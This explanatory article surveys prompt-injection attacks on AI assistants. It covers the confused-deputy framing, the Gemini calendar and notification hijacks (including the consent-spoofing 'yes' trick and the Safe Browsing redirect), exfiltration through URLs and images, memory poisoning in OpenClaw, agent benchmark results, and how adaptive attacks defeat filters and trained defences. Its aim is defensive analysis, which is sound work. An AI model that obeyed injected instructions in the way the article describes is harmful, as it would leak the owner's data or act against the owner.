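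The best cloud models seem harder to hijack than any model that fits on a phone. Kurakin and colleagues' AI attackers failed far more often against Gemini 4 Argon than against the open models. Attacks also transferred more easily from strong models to weak ones than the reverse. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none that had beaten a large open Qwen model worked on Opus. Someone targeting a phone could therefore reuse an attack that had beaten a stronger model, as well as practising on the phone itself.

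Only a few carefully trained models have this lead. None of these studies tested the large model that Siri uses for its most demanding tasks, so there is no good evidence yet on whether that model would resist malicious instructions in a stranger's email better than the model on the phone.

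## Why crafted text gets past passcodes and biometrics

Whichever model reads the stranger's email, the phone has normally finished checking the owner's face or passcode before the model starts. That check is authentication, which establishes who is using the device. Deciding whether a particular action is allowed is authorisation, and an injected instruction exploits the gap between the two:

1. The owner unlocks the phone with a face scan. The scan matches, and the keys to the phone's encrypted files become available.
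2. Apps can now read the data they have permission to use. The assistant can read and send mail because the owner agreed to this, perhaps months ago.
3. The owner asks for a summary of a new email. The assistant opens it with the owner's authority, as it would open any other.
4. The email contains the stranger's instruction to forward everything. It came through the mail provider in the usual way, so nothing on the phone blocked it.
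5. The model follows the instruction and calls the mail tool. A permitted app is using a permitted function, so the phone sends the emails.

The passcode, encryption and app permissions all work correctly during the attack, so a longer passcode would make no difference. The email can arrive overnight, while the phone is locked, and take effect when the owner asks for a summary the next morning.

App permissions are a coarse kind of authorisation. Once an owner lets an assistant send mail, that permission covers every later message. To stop the forwarding, some part of the system would have to determine whether the owner wanted these emails sent to this address. The model is poorly placed to do that because it reads the owner's request and the stranger's instruction in the same stream of text.

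In its coverage of RSAC's attack on Apple's on-device model, Fox News recommended Face ID and a strong passcode but added that these would not stop prompt injection.

### The confused deputy

Programmers ran into a similar problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

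Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in a protected directory called SYSX so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

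The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Security engineers now use Hardy's term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's authority to write debugging output and Tymshare's authority to write statistics, but no way to specify which one the operating system should apply.

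The Tymshare case closely resembles a hijacked assistant. Nobody had to steal a password. The operating system checked what the compiler was allowed to do, but not who had chosen the file. A phone similarly checks that an assistant may send mail, but not who chose the recipient. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security company, applies Hardy's term to AI agents and predicts that they will increase the number of "confusable deputies".

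However, Hardy's attacker ran the compiler and had some authority of their own. The stranger who sends the email has none and isn't using the phone; the victim is the one running the assistant. So while the compiler confused two people's authority, the assistant has only the owner's, which it uses to follow the stranger's instructions.

An attacker can also get more control over an assistant than anyone could have had over Hardy's compiler, which would do the same job whatever file name it was given. Apple's engineers distinguish two effects of an injection. In data poisoning, the assistant takes the right action with the wrong details, as when the owner asks to message their mother and the injected text changes the recipient to the attacker. This is very close to what happened at Tymshare. In action poisoning, the attacker chooses the action. For example, the owner asks for a summary of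 an email, and the assistant instead opens a malicious web page with the email's text added to the page's address.

These differences affect how well Hardy's remedy works. Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to write to other directories. If it used a list of forbidden names instead, someone would have had to update the list whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare tried letting the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using for each request, but soon had programs that needed more than two authorities.

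Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would pass it a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user with no capability for BILL could not direct the output there just by knowing the file's name.

Semgrep recommends capabilities for AI agents too, and they could work very well for a narrow task. An assistant asked only to summarise one email could receive a capability to read that email but none to send anything. The stranger's instruction would then fail, however persuasively it was worded.

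Broader requests are harder. If the owner says "reply to this and attach whatever they need", the assistant must be able to read files and send mail, and the stranger's wording can influence which file it attaches. The compiler's programmers could match a capability to each part of their code because they knew which part wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output. A model has no such separate parts, and decides what to do from everything in its context window.

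Prompt injection may be better described as a problem of information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence a trusted result. Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate confused deputy attacks to this property in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. If a stranger's email changes which file the assistant attaches, untrusted input has influenced the result, even if the assistant holds exactly the capabilities its task requires.

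### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Two studies of Google's Gemini assistant show the same thing happening in a product people use every day. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put hostile instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, in emails and in shared documents. The attacker needed an ordinary laptop and the victim's email address.

When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, the assistant read the title into its context window. Google had tried to prevent text from one service, such as the calendar, from immediately triggering another service's tools, such as smart-home controls. So the hidden instruction told Gemini to wait until the user said something like "thank you" before opening the windows. Gemini did so, because the action now followed a message from the user. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already published this trick,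 known as delayed tool invocation.

Nassi and colleagues also got Gemini to delete calendar events and to start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. They tested only their own accounts. Using a scoring method adapted from car security, they rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high-risk or worse. They assigned these scores themselves, but an attack that takes less than a day to prepare and needs no special equipment deserves a high likelihood score. Google added several defences but called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working.

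### A "yes" with two meanings

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, then looked for a way past those defences. Its *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attack that arrives in a notification. Gemini on Android has a tool for reading notifications, and their text can come from anyone who can message the owner by SMS or on WhatsApp, Slack, Signal or Instagram.

An injected notification could control what Gemini said even if it couldn't trigger any tools. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a WhatsApp message that the victim's manager had never sent, asking the victim to upload research documents to the manager's Google Drive. The attacker did not need to know whom the victim trusted, because the injected text could instruct Gemini to use the name of the first real sender it found among the notifications.

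It was harder to make Gemini open a window. SafeBreach first tried the old trick of waiting for the user to say "yes" or "thanks", and Gemini refused every time. But Gemini did open the window when the user asked directly, or when the injected text made it ask, "Do you want to open the window?" and the user said yes.

SafeBreach inferred from this that Google had added a consent check. Before using a powerful tool, the system apparently compared the user's reply with Gemini's last message and went ahead only if the reply made sense as permission. Google has not publicly described the check in these terms, so the details could be wrong, but the inference explains both the refusals and the attacks that later worked.

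The check was a reasonable attempt at authorisation because it looked for evidence that the user had agreed to the specific action. But it relied on the written record of the conversation, so an attacker who could influence what Gemini wrote could add a question to that record without the user understanding or hearing it. SafeBreach named this method Fake Context Alignment and developed two versions, then combined them.

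| Version | What the user heard | What the record also contained | What the user meant by "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | A phrase in Chinese, then "Is that all you needed me to do?" in English | The Chinese phrase, which asked whether to open the window | That was all |
| Silent link | "I'm sorry, I had an error, are you there?" | An on-screen link with the text "Do you want to open the window?" | I'm here |
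| Both together | An ordinary question in English | The question about the window, in Chinese, inside a silent link | An answer to the English question |

The foreign-language version relied on the user dismissing the Chinese as a glitch. The silent link worked because Gemini skipped hyperlinked text when speaking. Someone looking at the screen might have noticed the link, but people often use a voice assistant when they can't look. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* names driving as a particular concern. A voice assistant also makes the attack easier by opening the microphone after it asks a question, which invites the reply the attacker needs.

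With consent apparently given, SafeBreach could again open the victim's smart windows. It could also restart the Zoom attack, although Gemini now opened only web addresses that Google's Safe Browsing rated as safe. SafeBreach therefore redirected a safe-rated address to a link that opens the Zoom app. Gemini followed the redirect without asking for confirmation, and the phone joined a meeting and streamed video. In the demonstration, SafeBreach altered the test phone so that safebreach.com led to a server under its control. A real attacker would need to control a website with a clean record, which SafeBreach considers easy to arrange.

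Two results lasted beyond the conversation. In the first, Gemini silently asked whether to remember the user's name as "Danny". The user said yes to a harmless question in English, and Gemini stored the false name in its long-term memory. In the second, Gemini created a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. An attacker could use such a task to deliver new instructions, since each run would load the latest messages into the context window. Nassi and colleagues had not managed to save memories or schedule tasks with their earlier method. SafeBreach warns that a false memory could also affect the user's tablet, computer and smart speaker, because Gemini's memory is tied to the Google account rather than to one phone.

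SafeBreach published videos of the attacks but no success rates for the new method, so it is unclear how often a typical user would have been deceived by it. Google confirmed in November 2025 that an improved classifier, a program that screens for hostile text, stopped the attacks. Gemini's assistant relies on models in Google's data centres, so neither study is evidence about how well on-device models resist injection.

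Both studies show that a device lock gives little protection against crafted text. Locking the phone might not have interrupted the attack on the windows. According to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*, Gemini can read notifications and control most smart-home devices from the lock screen, though it asks the owner to unlock the phone for some personal content, such as the calendar. SafeBreach does not report whether its test phones were locked.

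### Flaws in Gemini's lock screen

In 2026, other researchers got Gemini to act on a locked phone without any hostile text. *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* (Cluley, 2026) describes the Android 16 flaw, which The Register reported in July. It affected phones whose owners had allowed Gemini on the lock screen but cut off its access to apps such as Messages.

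Someone holding such a phone could ask Gemini to send an SMS. Gemini would offer a "Continue" button that led to a PIN request. But if they pressed "Continue" and "Add attachment" at the same time, the phone skipped the PIN and let Gemini send the message. They could then type "@WhatsApp" to reconnect Gemini to WhatsApp, again without a PIN, and WhatsApp stayed connected after the owner unlocked the phone.

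A second route used Deep Research, a Gemini feature that compiles reports. Christan's *Android Lock Screen Bypass via Google Gemini Deep Research Remains Unpatched* describes using it to get past the lock screen of a fully updated Pixel 6a in under a minute. Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* quotes Christan's list of what an attacker could do next, which includes switching between Google accounts, reading the owner's Gemini conversations, and leaving calls and messages permanently available from the lock screen.

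Google's record of fixing these flaws is poor. *Android Lock Screen Bypass Through Google Gemini*, from the security company Payatu, describes a similar bypass that also involves pressing two controls together. Payatu's researcher reported it in March 2025 and published it that September. In June 2025, ndevtk's *android leak* reported that plugging in a USB keyboard could get past Gemini's PIN request, and that Google would not confirm whether its fix covered every way of opening an app from the lock screen. Christan had reported an earlier version of the Deep Research bypass and found in 2026 that Google's patch had not fully fixed it.

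Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (2026) dates Google's acknowledgement of the two-button flaw to May. In mid-July, a Google spokesperson told The Register that the company knew about the bug, that it also affected phones other than Google's Pixels, and that a fix would arrive that week. It is unclear whether that fix still works.

These were faults in access checks. The person holding the phone openly asked Gemini for what they wanted, and Gemini interpreted the request correctly, but the software didn't require the PIN first. Programmers know it should, even if they keep missing ways around the check. In SafeBreach's attack, by contrast, the person speaking to Gemini was the owner, so even a perfect PIN check would have let them through.

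The two problems therefore need different precautions. Cluley advises owners to stop Gemini from working while the phone is locked, or at least from making calls and sending messages. This removes most of what a thief could exploit, but it would not protect an owner who unlocks the phone and then asks Gemini to read out a notification containing hostile text.

### Authenticating one action at a time

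Unlocking a phone shows only that the owner was there at the start of a session. TotalRecall Reloaded, the tool that copies pictures from Microsoft's Recall, exploited the same limitation by waiting for the owner to sign in. A phone can authenticate the owner again right before an important action and show exactly what that action is.

When someone pays by phone, the screen often shows who will receive the money and how much, and the owner approves that one payment with a face, a fingerprint or a passcode. European Union rules for many online payments also require an authentication code tied to the amount and the recipient, so changing either invalidates the code.

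The same design would help against the stranger's email. Before sending anything, the phone could show a message such as "Forward 4,000 emails to this address, then delete them?" and ask for a face scan. An owner who had asked only for a summary would very likely spot the attack.

Apple has built some of this into App Intents, its system for letting apps offer actions that Siri can call as tools. Each action has one of three authentication policies, which Apple's *IntentAuthenticationPolicy* defines:

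| Policy | When the action can run |
|---|---|
| Always allowed | At any time, including when the device is locked |
| Requires authentication | Only after the person has authenticated |
| Requires local device authentication | Only after the person has unlocked the device that runs the action |

Apple's *authenticationPolicy* lists "always allowed" as the default policy for an action. Developers can build an action on one of Apple's schemas, which are standard templates for common jobs such as deleting photos. Each schema has a default policy based on how sensitive the action and its data are. A developer can make that policy stricter, but trying to weaken it produces an error when they build the app. NowSecure warns that the policies do not protect every action automatically, so a developer who forgets to set one for a custom action could leave it open to anyone holding the phone.

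These policies do little against the stranger's email, despite their names. Apple's engineers present them as a defence against an attacker "in physical possession of a locked device", the kind of person who exploited Gemini's lock-screen flaws. The engineers treat an unlocked phone as authenticated, so if the owner is already using the phone when Siri receives an injected instruction to delete their photos, the policy's condition has been met.

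Confirmation is more relevant here than authentication, and Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* lists the two separately. Before Siri runs an action, the system estimates the risk from what the action can do and what is happening on the device at the time. If the risk is high, the system prompts the owner to confirm, and the action doesn't run if the owner refuses. When a developer asked how Apple stops attackers from hijacking its models, an engineer in Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) gave confirmation prompts as an example and did not mention passcodes or Face ID.

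Against an injected instruction, it is more important for the owner to see the action before approving it than to prove their identity, because the attacker can neither tap a button on the owner's screen nor supply the owner's face. A fresh face scan does stop someone else who picks up the unlocked phone from approving the action, and the owner may pay more attention to it than to an "OK" button. It is also harder to confuse with ordinary conversation than the spoken "yes" that SafeBreach exploited. But a driver can't safely read a screen before every action, and a voice assistant that required this would be much less useful.

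Even a new passcode or biometric check proves only that the owner approved something. If the model writes the description of the action, the attacker may be able to influence that description too. The owner could then scan their face to approve "Finish summary" while the phone sends their mail. Ordinary software should therefore write the description from the details of the tool call.

The description also has to include the details that matter. In Apple's example of data poisoning, the owner does want to send a message, so a prompt that asked only "Send this message?" would seem normal. The owner could catch the attack only if the prompt showed the recipient and they read it. Even when a prompt is accurate, the owner can approve it for the wrong reason. The email that falsely claims a department head has approved a travel refund could lead to a prompt that correctly shows the amount and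 recipient, and the owner might approve it because they believed the claim.

Some attacks involve no suspicious action for the phone to check. If an email only distorts its own summary, the assistant never calls a tool, so no prompt appears. If Gemini invents a message from the owner's manager asking for research documents, the owner may upload them themselves, passing every passcode and fingerprint check.

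## How data leaves the device when the model is local

"On-device" means that the model runs on the phone, but its output can still go anywhere the assistant can send it. A summary on the screen stays with the owner, but a text message travels over the mobile network to its recipient, whether a local model or a cloud model wrote it.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

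- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Researchers have demonstrated such thefts in products including ChatGPT, Slack, Google's NotebookLM and Anthropic's iPhone app. A single tool can provide all three capabilities. One connector for the code-sharing site GitHub could read public bug reports (which anyone can file), open the user's private code and publish proposed changes.

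The attacker needs all three, so removing any one of them completely should prevent the theft. Other harms may remain, depending on which one the developer removes.

If the assistant has no access to private data, an attacker has nothing to steal but could still use it to post spam from the owner's account or spend the owner's money. Apple's engineers therefore widen the third condition from communication to any action with side effects. Private data is also hard to remove completely, because the conversation may be private. In Brave's attack on Tabstack, the agent leaked the conversation.

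Removing untrusted content is the most thorough option, since the hostile instruction never reaches the model. But it would prevent the model from summarising a stranger's email, and developers can easily overlook some untrusted text, such as the title of a calendar invitation.

Removing external communication is usually the most practical option, and Willison found that vendors generally fixed these flaws by closing the route the data had taken. The data then stays where it is even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. However, the developer has to find every route, and the model can still delete files or mislead the owner.

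The three capabilities can be spread across separate conversations. An assistant could read a hostile web page on Monday, save a line from it, and act on that line on Thursday, when it has access to the owner's messages and can send mail. A safeguard that checks each conversation separately might miss this.

### The ways out

A web address can carry data as well as a destination. Suppose the code for the owner's burglar alarm is 4829. If the assistant requests a page on the attacker's site and adds 4829 to the end of the address, the attacker can read the code in the site's request records, even if the page doesn't exist.

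Images can leak data in the same way, as they did in the EchoLeak attack. Many apps fetch any image that an answer refers to, so even a model with no tools can send data out by putting it in an image address.

| Route | How the data travels | Who receives it | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message or email | The assistant sends it to a number or address in the hostile text | The attacker | Nothing, unless the phone asks for confirmation |
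| Calendar invitation | The assistant writes it into an event and invites the attacker | The attacker | Nothing, unless the phone asks for confirmation |
| Web request | The assistant opens an address containing it, or submits a form | The attacker | Nothing, unless the phone asks for confirmation |
| Image | The app loads an image whose address contains it | The attacker | Open the answer |
| Link | The answer includes a link whose address contains it | The attacker | Tap the link |
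| Cloud search | The assistant includes it in a query | The search provider | Ask for something that needs a search |
| Synced history or memory | The assistant's records copy themselves to the owner's other devices | Anyone who gets into those devices or the account | Leave syncing on |
| The owner | The owner pastes a poisoned answer somewhere or acts on it | Whoever the answer directs them to | Believe the answer |

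A revealing search query is a loss of privacy rather than a theft, because the search provider is not normally an attacker. Syncing is useful and often well protected. Apple (2026) said that the new Siri's app would sync conversations privately through iCloud. But syncing can spread hostile text along with the owner's own words, as SafeBreach warned about false memories in Gemini.

A local model can use any of these routes if its developer provides them. While on, airplane mode blocks the routes that need a connection, but it doesn't stop the owner from believing a false answer.

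### One hostile email, three designs

Suppose the owner's sister once texted them the alarm code. The stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to find the code and send it to the stranger. When the owner asks for a summary, the model follows the instruction as far as it can.

In the safest design, a summariser with no tools or network connection passes only this email to a local model and displays the result. The attacker doesn't get the code because it is in the Messages app, which the model can't search.

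The attacker can still choose what goes in the summary, such as a false warning that the alarm company has found a fault and wants the owner to ring a number and confirm the code. The attacker could have written this openly in the email, but the owner may find it more believable in the assistant's words, without the odd phrasing that often reveals a scam. If the owner rings the number and reads out the code, the attacker gets it even though the model never went online.

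Small changes to the summariser make it less safe. If it summarises the whole inbox at once, the hostile email is in the same context window as the other emails and could make the model leave out a bank's fraud warning or misreport what the sister wrote. If one of those emails contains the alarm code and the app loads images in its summaries, the model can put the code in an image address, which the app sends out when it loads the image. The app around the model therefore has to be offline too.

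The second design uses the same local model but lets it search the owner's messages and send new ones. The model searches for "alarm code", and the search tool puts the sister's text into its context window. The model then calls the messaging tool with the code and the stranger's number. Unless something outside the model stops the message, the attacker gets the code within seconds. No AI company receives the email, the code or the summary, so a promise that the model runs entirely on the device would still be true.

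The third design is a cloud agent with a browser and access to the owner's messages. The code leaves the phone as soon as the agent looks it up, and with ordinary cloud inference the provider can read it. Private cloud inference would prevent the provider from reading it, but with either kind of inference the agent can still open the attacker's page with the code in the URL.

The page the browser opens can also contain further instructions, so the attacker can respond to what the agent reveals and ask for something else. If the browser is signed in to the owner's accounts, the agent may be able to act in those too. Willison's collection *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a similar attack on Antigravity, Google's program for writing software. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page made to look like a technical guide. Gemini collected passwords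 and code from the user's workspace, then used a browser agent to send them to a malicious site.

The stranger gets the alarm code in both the second and third designs, although one model is local and the other is in the cloud. Keeping the model local protects the code from the AI provider. To keep the code from the stranger, the developer has to limit what the model can read or send.

### Leaks without an attacker

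The day after Apple announced the new Siri in June 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that private inference protects users only against whoever runs the model. Green thinks it probably does this well. But an assistant that can only perform inference, with no way to contact the outside world, keeps the user's files safe and can do little except summarise them. To be useful, it has to communicate with the outside world, and the user's privacy then depends on its judgement about what to reveal.

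Green's example is a business dinner for six. The agent reads the owner's messages to find out when the guests are free and what they can eat, then searches for a restaurant, books a table and sends invitations. One guest, Mike, is severely allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. The quickest way to find a suitable restaurant might be to send a powerful search model thirty facts about the guests and ask for a recommendation. But the owner's messages also reveal that Mike is having an affair, and the agent has to recognise that this fact doesn't belong in the query.

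Nobody attacks the agent in this example. The search company would learn about Mike even if the model ran on the phone or in a flawless private cloud. Green suspects that some companies would have little reason to prevent this, because the same company may run the search engine and write the agent's instructions, and the queries are valuable for advertising. Green is also concerned that a government could order such an agent to report evidence of crimes, which private inference would not prevent.

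The dinner is hypothetical, and Green doesn't measure what any real agent sends. A careful developer could have the agent search only by place, date and table size, then check the menus for peppercorn locally. The search company would learn much less, though it would still know where and when six people planned to eat.

The older Siri appears to have sent more data than users might expect. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) examined its network traffic and found messaging data, the names of active apps and the user's location going to Apple's servers. Some requests meant for ChatGPT also went to Siri's search service. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, discloses that Siri may send contextual data such as the names of contacts and installed apps. Apple says it uses this data only to understand requests and doesn't tie it to the user's account.

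### Whether Siri's models can reach the internet

A reader of Green's essay objected that the new Siri's models have no access to the public internet. The reader said that software on the phone coordinates each request and that general knowledge comes from an index Apple compiled in advance.

Apple's statements support part of this. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI* quotes Federighi, Apple's head of software, on a "System Orchestrator" that coordinates access to personal content and app actions. He also said that answers about current events draw on Apple's World Knowledge Service, and that Google Search is not the foundation of the system. But neither Federighi nor Apple said in the interview or the announcement that the models have no internet access. Apple's description of the Google servers that handle tool use doesn't address the question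 either.

Siri searches the web for some requests, as Apple explains in its September privacy notice. According to Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, Siri may then send all or part of the request to Apple, which may store it. Apple labels these searches with a random identifier that changes several times an hour, and may use them to train its search models. Users can stop Apple from storing searches for this purpose, but a separate setting controls whether Apple keeps Siri searches to improve Siri.

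This is a milder version of the leak Green describes. A question about Mike's allergy could go to Private Cloud Compute, which deletes it, but also produce a search that Apple keeps. Apple would not know who asked unless the wording revealed it.

If the reader is right, the design makes theft harder. An injected instruction couldn't make the model contact the attacker's site directly, and a query to Apple's service wouldn't reach the attacker. But Siri can draft emails, prepare messages and use other companies' apps. Someone who books a table through a restaurant app gives the booking details to the app's maker, whose privacy policy then applies.

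### Tests of agents that operate phones

Scientific American reported in June that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri outside Apple's demonstrations. The best evidence on phone assistants comes from experimental Android agents, many of which look at the screen and tap, swipe and type as a person would.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built 142 tasks in 13 Android apps for *MobileWorldSafety*. In each one, the user asks for something harmless, and the attacker's text is in material the agent is likely to read during the task, such as an email, a web page, a social media post, an invoice or a reply from an outside tool. When the agent finishes, a program checks the phone's state, for example whether an email has gone to the attacker's address. An AI model judges the unclear cases, and it agreed with human reviewers on 92% of the 76 cases that both judged.

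| Agent's model | Tasks in which it never reached the hostile text | Attacks that succeeded when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18 | 51.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 47.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 44.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 40.4% |

The middle column shows why the smallest model, MAI-UI-8B, is less safe than it looks. It often got lost before reaching the attack. If Chen and colleagues had counted those runs as safe, its attack success rate would have been only 25%. Gemini 3 Pro was best at navigating the apps, but it completed the user's task and resisted the attack in only 30% of the runs that reached the hostile text.

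Three kinds of harm were common with most of the agents: disclosing sensitive information, disrupting the user's work and fabricating content. Of these, only disclosure requires a way to get data out. Chen and colleagues think disruption and fabrication often succeeded because the hostile instructions looked like ordinary steps in the task. Financial harm was much less common, except with Gemini 3 Pro.

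Reasoning before acting didn't help in this study. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 57.9% of the time with reasoning on and 51.2% with it off, mainly because the model partly carried out some instructions when reasoning, where it otherwise gave up. Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning made models more secure, so its effect may depend on the kind of task.

These results come from models released in 2025 and early 2026, most of which are far too large for a phone. They show what can happen when a model controls a phone, wherever the model runs. *Not an A11y* (2026) reports results for two open-weight models of a size that some people run on their own computers, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Attacks on Gemma through notifications succeeded 80% of the time, and some attacks through content inside apps succeeded up to 95% of the time. Qwen resisted several of the attacks better.

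*MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents on 1,111 examples and found that whether an attack succeeded depended more on the attacker's goal and the app than on the model. Attacks worked at least 30% of the time in Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, where other people's posts and listings fill much of the screen. They worked less often in WhatsApp and Telegram, where short chat bubbles leave less room for hostile text.

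All these rates could understate what a determined attacker can do. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileProbe*, point out that most tests place the hostile text at a fixed point, and some count an agent as safe if it takes a route that avoids the text. Their system watches the agent do the task, then plants the text where the agent is about to make an important decision and keeps improving the wording. In 83 attack scenarios across 12 apps, its attacks succeeded more often than those written by people. A real attacker usually can't watch the victim's agent, but could practise on a copy of it.

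### OpenClaw

Agent software described as "local" can still send a user's data to the cloud. One example is OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. People run it on their own computers or on rented servers and give it instructions through messaging apps. It keeps its memory in ordinary files and can run commands. Many users connect it to a cloud model, so the text it reads goes to that model's provider. These users face the privacy risks of the cloud and also have an agent that can act on their own machines.

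Researchers have hijacked OpenClaw in several ways. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) put hostile text in one tool's result to make the agent call another tool of the attacker's choice. One version of the attack succeeded 66.8% of the time against a model with no added defences. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested a wider range of attacks, from gathering information about the computer to stealing data. These succeeded 19.4% of the time overall against OpenClaw, and between 16.0% and 54.9% of the time against five products based on it. Early steps, such as exploring the system, generally worked more often than the theft itself.

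OpenClaw's memory files let an attacker separate the injection from the theft. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested each stage on its own. In one scenario, the file describing the owner listed an attacker-controlled address as the owner's usual backup location, and the paper tested whether the agent would later send the owner's credentials there. At that stage, the agent doesn't have to read anything from a stranger, because the false information is already in the owner's files.

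*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in which anyone could email an OpenClaw agent named Fiu and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails in several languages, with tricks such as fake emergencies and messages from "you from the future", but the secret never leaked. Fiu ran on a rented server and used Claude Opus 4.6, a cloud model trained to resist prompt injection. It also had a short list of rules that specifically protected the file.

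At the success rate that Dziemian and colleagues found for the slightly older Opus 4.5, about 30 of the emails to Fiu would have worked. But their contestants could see how the model responded, whereas Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply to emails, so most of its attackers got no feedback. Fiu also had an unusually clear sign of an attack. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant in everyday use would more likely receive one hostile email among dozens of genuine ones, and if it ran on a phone, it would use a much smaller model. Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection, but suspects that a smaller or less capable model would have produced a different result.

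## Which defences limit the harm, and who can apply them

Developers can use filters, labels or training to try to stop a model from following a stranger's instructions. They can also assume it will sometimes follow them, and restrict what it can do when that happens. Both kinds of defence are mostly ordinary software or extra training, so few strictly need a server.

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks can fail when attackers adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaking or prompt injection. Most had originally stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, trained attack models and a competition with more than 500 people. The adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

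Those attackers had plenty of computing power and often knew how the defence worked. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, closer to an ordinary criminal. An AI model rewrote each injection over six rounds. It was given the success rate of earlier versions but not told which defence it faced. The agents did simulated jobs such as banking and booking travel. With no defence, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, an older cloud model from OpenAI. Later percentages from this study are also for GPT-4o-mini unless another model is named.

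### Filters

Filters that check a model's input and output are usually small, separate models. Ma and colleagues tested several that screen incoming text for injected instructions, and three did much worse once the attacker could adapt.

| Filter | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

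Nasr and colleagues got past the PIGuard filter 71% of the time, and past ProtectAI's filter and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time. Their automated attacker could see the confidence score each filter gave for a text being hostile, which made it easier to improve the wording. Someone attacking a cloud service normally can't see this score, but an attacker who managed to extract a filter stored on a phone could read it as often as they liked.

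Injections are hard to filter because they don't have to look like attacks. One that got past ProtectAI's filter was written as a note about company policy, requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a particular file. A filter strict enough to block this would also block many genuine office notes. The ProtectAI and PIGuard filters already cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed text the agents needed.

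Filters are small enough to run easily on a phone. One version of Meta's PromptGuard has 86 million parameters, compared with 3 billion for the smaller of Apple's two on-device models. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one layer of protection because they stop careless attackers.

### Labels and training

Developers can also help the model recognise outside text. Spotlighting marks that text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these methods, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack described the attacker's actions as a security check that the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against that attack, because the attacker's actions appear to be part of carrying out the request.

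Training goes further by showing the model many injections and rewarding it for ignoring them. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, followed 2% of fixed attacks but 96% of adapted ones. The best commercial models do better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic figures showing that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An attacker who sends one email will probably fail against such a model, but one who can keep trying has a good chance of succeeding.

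A model trained to resist prompt injection keeps that resistance wherever it runs, and the user pays nothing extra for each request. But usually only the company that makes the model can provide this training, and a phone has to download the new version.

### Planning before reading

A more ambitious approach keeps all untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known example, CaMeL, in 2025.

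Suppose the owner says, "Send the plumber the document he asks for in his latest email." CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows:

1. A planning model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the document's name and the plumber's address, opens the document and sends it.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts those two details. It has no tools.
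3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from and who may see it.
4. Before sending anything, the software applies a fixed rule. For example, the rule might allow private documents to go only to people in the owner's contacts.

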